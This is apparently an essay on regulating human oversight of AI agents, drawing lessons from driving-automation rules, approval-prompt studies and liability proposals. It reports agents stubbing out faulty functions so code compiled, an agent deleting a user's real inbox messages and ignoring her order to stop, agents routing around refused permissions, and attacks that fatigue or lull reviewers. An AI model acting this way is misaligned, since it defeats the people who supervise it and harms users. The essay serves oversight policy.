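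People can use these abilities before, during or after the work, in practices that Passi and Singh call steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Steering means setting the agent's instructions and limits in advance. Monitoring works best with a few well-chosen signals. For example, the laboratory's lead researcher plots the movement of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when the fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can look normal even when the agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame, so it cannot replace a later audit.

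Auditing agents' work can take a long time. In a separate study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The fieldwork covers a laboratory that tests agents rather than one that depends on them for daily work. It is good evidence of how a right answer can conceal a wrong method, but it cannot show how often that happens.

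### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some projects produce far more code than one person could check line by line. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the job took 11 days. That is about 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute over an eight-hour day. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

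Dissanayake's participants needed 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a hidden mistake in a single function. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, averaging 370 lines each. At that rate, checking just one function per file would have taken Sumner 261 hours, or about 11 days without sleep. This comparison is rough because the participants' time included instructing the agent, and Sumner could compare each new file with the original. But most files probably contain many functions, so a full review would have taken much longer.

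Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's existing tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. They made nearly 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, with instructions to look for faults. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

Sumner spent most of his time supervising the process. He read the agents' outputs, compared a lot of the old code with the new code himself, and checked that the tests were really running. A few minutes into the main translation, he noticed that the agents were interfering with one another's work and changed their instructions. Later, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders to make the program compile, and he had that fixed too.

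The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Several came from lines of code that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one kind of check always runs in Zig but is left out of the finished version of a Rust program, so a necessary step inside one such check stopped running. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had reasons to present the project favourably, but he describes the faults in detail.

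Code translation suits this kind of oversight unusually well because the new program should do what the old one does. A company that asks an agent to design a new payment system has no old program to compare it with, so someone must first decide what the tests should require.

### More work between checks

Agents can now do several days' worth of human work between checks. The research group METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the time horizon was about one hour.

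These time-horizon estimates are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A time horizon also does not measure how long an agent runs, since the agent may finish much faster than a person would.

Even so, a supervisor may have a lot of work to check at once. A 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working days, and the model fails about half of tasks that long. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, the reviewer needs 2.7 hours. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued for another year and people handed over tasks ten times as long, the reviewer would need 27 hours to check each one.

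Supervisors can break a long task into stages and check each one, but this loses some of the time the agent saves. They can also leave more of the checking to tests, as Sumner did. Tests work less well where success is a matter of judgment, and models are weaker there too. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff had to read the designs to judge them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

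## Which driving lessons hold for AI agents

Lawmakers cannot simply copy the driving rules, because checking days of an agent's work is a different job from braking within seconds, but they can still learn from how those rules turned out. The table applies the timing test to the main cases.

| Case | What was known | Form of rule | Trigger | Result | Route for revision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
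| US seat-belt interlock, 1974 models | Few wore belts; trial drivers disliked the device | Design | Delay to passive restraints | Banned by Congress | Act of Congress | Premature |
| US impaired-driving law, 2021 | Heavy death toll; no passive alcohol sensor | Performance, no pass mark | Drink-driving deaths | No standard yet | Extension to 2027, yearly reports | Premature if binding today |
| US distraction guidelines, 2013 | Long glances raise crash risk | Voluntary test | New in-car electronics | Touchscreens kept spreading | Agency can amend | Binding limit on long glances arguably overdue |
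| EU distraction warnings, 2019–2026 | Cameras could detect long looks down | Performance | 2019 safety law | In all new cars; effect unknown | New requirements due by July 2027 | Timely, but with little lead time |
| UN Regulation 157, 2020 | Simulator studies; no car on sale | Performance, with fixed times | Makers needed a route to approval | Few cars sold | Regular amendments | Early but reasonable |
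| US Level 2 monitoring | Deaths since 2016; cameras on sale by 2018 | Recalls and crash reports | Fatal crashes | No federal standard | Case by case | Delayed since about mid-2023 |
| UN Regulation 171, 2024 | Deaths recorded; cameras in use | Performance and reporting | New features outran the old rule | Hands-off driving allowed a year later | Regular amendments | Timely at first; extensions outran the data |

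China's standard does not take effect until January 2027, so it has no result to judge yet.

The interlock did worst, because the ban that followed it also blocked milder warnings. Rules that began with a narrow use and had a set process for amendment have fared better, though none yet has crash figures showing that it saves lives. These seven cases suggest six lessons to test against the conditions in which people supervise agents, but they are too few to establish a general law.

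### How supervising an agent differs from driving

The plainest difference is how much time the person has to respond. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend giving a driver 5 to 15 seconds to get ready, because the car keeps moving in the meantime. An agent can usually wait overnight for an answer. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes. A graduate student whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. That would be reckless in a Level 2 car, but it is reasonable if the agent can't do anything serious without asking.

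Some of an agent's actions also finish too quickly for a person to take over. A command can delete a database before anyone has read the first line of the log. The useful equivalent of a driver's takeover time is a pause before the command runs.

A driver supervises one car, whereas Sumner had up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than their reviewers can keep up, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before a failure gets through. If ten agents each sent an employee 100 prompts a day, reading them would take more than nine hours at 33 seconds per prompt, the time people needed with the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested.

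An agent may also detect things its overseer cannot, whereas a driver can recognise a stopped car as well as any camera can. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from image patterns that no doctor can see. Asking the doctor to verify its findings by eye would achieve little, and a doctor who overruled it might make the result worse. In such cases people can still limit what the system may do and compare its findings with later biopsies.

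Finally, most agents reach users without being examined by any authority. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank brief that applies British vehicle law to agents, treats this as a crucial difference. A self-driving car in Britain must be authorised before it goes on the road, so its user can rely on that check. Someone buying an office agent can rely only on the seller's claims and whatever testing they can afford.

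### A hundred prompts a day

Suppose an agent shows an employee 100 approval prompts on each of 250 working days. One prompt in 1,000 is for an action that would cause harm. The employee rejects half of these harmful actions and approves everything else.

Over the year, the employee sees 25,000 prompts, of which 25 are harmful. The employee approves 12 or 13 of the harmful ones, or about one a month. An average of 999 harmless prompts, all approved, come between one harmful prompt and the next, over ten working days. The employee refuses only one prompt in 2,000, or about one every four weeks, and so gets little practice at refusing.

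Catching half is probably optimistic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that overreached, but they met one every two or three prompts. If the employee caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, nearly 22 of the 25 harmful actions would get through.

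Now suppose the agent asks only before actions that nobody can undo. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Each prompt covers one action, and 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, which is Anthropic's estimate for agents built by other companies.
- Ten of the 25 harmful actions are irreversible.
- With so few prompts to read, the employee catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones instead of 50 per cent.
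- Under either system, later checks undo 90 per cent of the reversible harm in time.

| In a year | Prompt for everything | Prompt only for irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 25,000 | 200 |
| Irreversible harmful actions that get through | 5 | 2 |
| Reversible harmful actions that run | 7.5 | 15 |
| Reversible harm not undone in time | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Lasting harms | 5.75 | 3.5 |

Prompting less does better here only because the employee pays more attention. If the employee still caught half, the lasting harms would rise to 6.5, more than under prompting for everything. Later checks matter as much. If they undid less than 60 per cent of the reversible harm, selective prompting would do worse even with the more attentive employee. But at 33 seconds a prompt, the selective system saves about 227 hours a year, some of which the company could spend on those checks.

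Evidence on whether fewer prompts improve attention is mixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When software sent this reviewer every action, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent only 64 per cent of actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious request among dozens of routine ones. But the simulation's result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed. In Yan's experiment with real people, those who saw ten prompts blocked no more of the overreaching actions than those who saw 18. Their decisions took only about two minutes in total, though, too short for much fatigue to set in.

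Selective prompting also needs software that can tell which actions are irreversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script and so authorises whatever the script contains. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by potential damage as well as by reversibility. This is wise because taking a shop's website offline for a day is easy to reverse but expensive.

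Leaving the choice to users may not work either. Yan asked one group to write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of overreach.

### Incident reports before interface rules

NHTSA could collect crash reports without a measure of driver attention. A regulator could likewise use incident reports to learn how agents cause harm before choosing which prompt or screen to require. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but this requirement does not cover most coding agents.

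A car crash leaves wreckage and usually a police report, whereas a wrongly deleted record may go unnoticed for months. Htin adds that companies can keep failures in internal logs or behind non-disclosure agreements. Reporting could also become a substitute for action, as it may have at NHTSA.

A reporting duty for AI agents could list outcomes that are hard to dispute, such as destroyed data, unauthorised payments and private information sent to the wrong person. Companies should also report how many actions their agents took and how many prompts people answered, so that the regulator can calculate incident rates, which NHTSA still cannot do for driver assistance. The lesson that regulators should collect incident data first holds for rules about screens and prompts, but they don't need it before requiring a stop button that works.

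### A safe default when nobody answers

If a Level 3 driver ignores a takeover request, the car stops. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar approach in several companies' agents, which pause before a consequential action and resume only when a person makes an explicit, recorded decision. Pausing an agent is usually less disruptive than stopping a car, which can block a motorway lane.

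Pausing for approval can cause harm when the agent is halfway through a job. Suppose it is moving a customer to a cheaper insurance policy. It cancels the old policy, then asks for permission to buy the new one, and nobody answers, so the customer is left uninsured. Within a single database, software can undo a group of changes if one of them fails, but it cannot make another company take back a cancellation. The agent should have asked about the whole sequence before it started, or bought the new policy first.

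The pause also has to work when the agent makes a mistake. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was just more text for the model to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when someone refuses permission.

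This lesson carries over better than any other, provided that software outside the AI model enforces the pause and the developer works out a safe stopping point for each kind of task. An immediate stop is not safe for every task. An agent defending a network against an attack, for example, may do more damage by halting than by continuing within strict limits.

### Tested results before particular signals

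A rule based on results would require measuring what share of an agent's serious mistakes its supervisors catch, and leave the developer to design the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* shows why the design alone is a poor guide to how well supervisors catch mistakes. The interface built for the study spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and an inspector with a list of desirable features might well have approved it. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

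Attention is also a weaker sign of effective oversight when reviewing an AI agent's work than when driving, because a reviewer can read every line of a faulty function without understanding it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, heart and breathing measurements were no better than gaze at showing who had caught a mistake.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more useful measurement, the share of an agent's work that people must review to reach a given reliability. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working on their own. But to reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A buyer could use such figures to estimate how many reviewers to hire.

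Tests can mislead too, as Ford's five-second distraction limit did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, but warn that employers could use such tests for workplace surveillance and that people may learn to pass them instead of supervising well. A test may also overstate the ability of people who have just taken another. Dissanayake's participants caught 28 per cent of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how they had done. That improvement is encouraging for training, though practice may explain part of it.

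Results are the better basis for a rule when experts agree on what counts as a mistake and testers can make planted mistakes nearly as rare as real ones. Nobody has a valid test yet for open-ended research or strategy, so setting a pass mark for that work would repeat the error of section 24220.

### Evidence before wider permissions

WP.29 extended Regulation 171 to hands-off driving before any yearly reports were due. Users widen an AI agent's permissions even more casually. For example, someone who has approved the same command 50 times may tell the agent to stop asking. But those approvals may reflect habit rather than trust, since practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

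Developers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train a model on which plans users approve, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then approve more plans while checking them less carefully.

Scheduled reviews are difficult because models change every few months. After two years of collecting reports, an authority would be studying models that few people still used. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the tasks that agents could complete would by then be about a hundred times longer.

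But agents also produce evidence much faster than cars. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one action in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 actions without serious harm. At 100 actions a day, one employee's agent would take 300 working days to reach that number, while a thousand employees' agents would reach it in a morning. This assumes that the actions are independent and that someone notices every harm. The second assumption is doubtful when damage surfaces slowly.

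The lesson therefore holds for AI agents, but reviews of an agent's permissions should be timed by how much the agent is used and by each significant change of model, rather than by fixed dates. A fixed date still suits review of the rule itself, because legislators are likely to leave an outdated rule alone unless they are required to revisit it.

### Common signals once designs converge

Drivers still have to relearn the warning signals when they switch to another make of Level 2 car, and people who use several agents have the same problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the products differ. For example, the coding agent Devin stops once for its plan and again for the finished code, whereas Claude Code can ask about each edit. Even a single product varies, since Claude Code's auto mode is still off by default for enterprise customers,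 according to the software vendor Hyrax.

*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) describes the common complaint that standards lag behind new products and protect established companies. Agents add another problem, because the people overseeing them need different information. Every driver needs to know about a stopped car, but an accountant approving a payment needs to know the amount and the payee, while a biologist needs to know which flies an agent measured. A familiar signal may also be easier to abuse. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries.

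AI agents now commonly pause for permission, but they differ in what they then show the person, so it is too early to prescribe screen designs. Rules may already be able to standardize labels for a few facts, most importantly whether an action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing this in every permission prompt. Euro NCAP was similarly selective about which car controls should be physical.

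### When the supervisor is only nominal

Htin calls a supervisor like the one in the Tempe crash a "liability sponge", much the same idea as Elish's moral crumple zone. He wants courts to look at the companies too. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If a better approval screen costs €10,000 and removes a 5 per cent chance of losing €500,000, the expected saving is €25,000, so a company that refuses to pay for it is negligent under this test.

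Htin would also presume that the developer was negligent when an agent causes harm nobody can explain, unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard. The presumption would help victims who can't see inside the system. The exception is too generous, because a developer could document full compliance with the standard and still have an approval screen on which almost nobody notices a dangerous command.

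Interface bases its liability proposal on the protection that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act gives the user-in-charge. Its brief sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, where the user decides when and how the agent acts, the user would bear most of the liability. Liability would shift towards developers as the user's control shrinks, and developers of Level 5 agents might face strict liability, meaning they would pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Interface also suggests an insurance scheme in which insurers compensate victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

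The principle is sound, but the levels are hard to apply. A carmaker seeks approval for a particular Level 3 system, whereas a programmer can take a few seconds to switch Claude Code from asking about every command to asking about none. The same agent might therefore change level several times in an afternoon, and a court would need the logs to determine who was in charge when any damage occurred. Interface itself says that measuring autonomy is an open problem, and that there was not yet evidence from British roads that the vehicle law works.

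A fair objection is that users who expect the developer to pay may give an agent access to their bank account and stop watching it. Interface recognises this and would not fully exempt either party from liability. Liability should depend on what the supervisor could realistically have noticed and stopped. An employee who ignored a clear warning would then share the blame, unlike one who approved a harmless-looking file name at the end of 700 prompts.

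### Waiting for evidence or acting early

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, questions whether oversight mandates work. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe, which lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability. In 2025 he told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

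Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green wrote about government decisions before today's agents existed, but the experiments with approval prompts support his first criticism. That support is weaker when people have better information, because Hossain's volunteers caught about three-quarters of unsafe requests when they used the best screen.

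People who would rather wait before mandating oversight can cite the same evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, which is a weak basis for a binding rule. Mandatory prompts could also reduce output. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though keener users may have adopted it first. Users might also learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines.

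Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, but an agent acts. Like Bainbridge, they argue that skills fade without use, so delay would leave fewer people able to supervise. They want developers to add deliberate friction, such as making reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and employers to rotate staff, enforce breaks and keep people practising the work by hand. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) supports acting before the evidence is complete when AI connects to critical systems, because a failure there can spread before anyone measures the risk.

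The case for acting early is stronger than the case for these remedies. Most of them come from research on other kinds of automation, and some are new proposals. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. NHTSA received a similar warning from its 1973 rental-car trial. A rule requiring a pop-up that makes reviewers explain each approval could be dropped because users resent it, as the seat-belt interlock requirement was.

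Green's critique, however, gives regulators little reason to wait. If nobody knows whether people can supervise an agent, a company cannot use human supervision to justify letting the agent make large payments or reject job applicants. The company should have to show that supervision works or restrict what the agent may do. Green proposes public approval of each system, which makes sense for a welfare agency but would be unworkable for every firm that buys an office agent. A duty to show that oversight works is easier to extend to private companies, and regulators can impose it without prescribing any particular prompt, camera or warning light.
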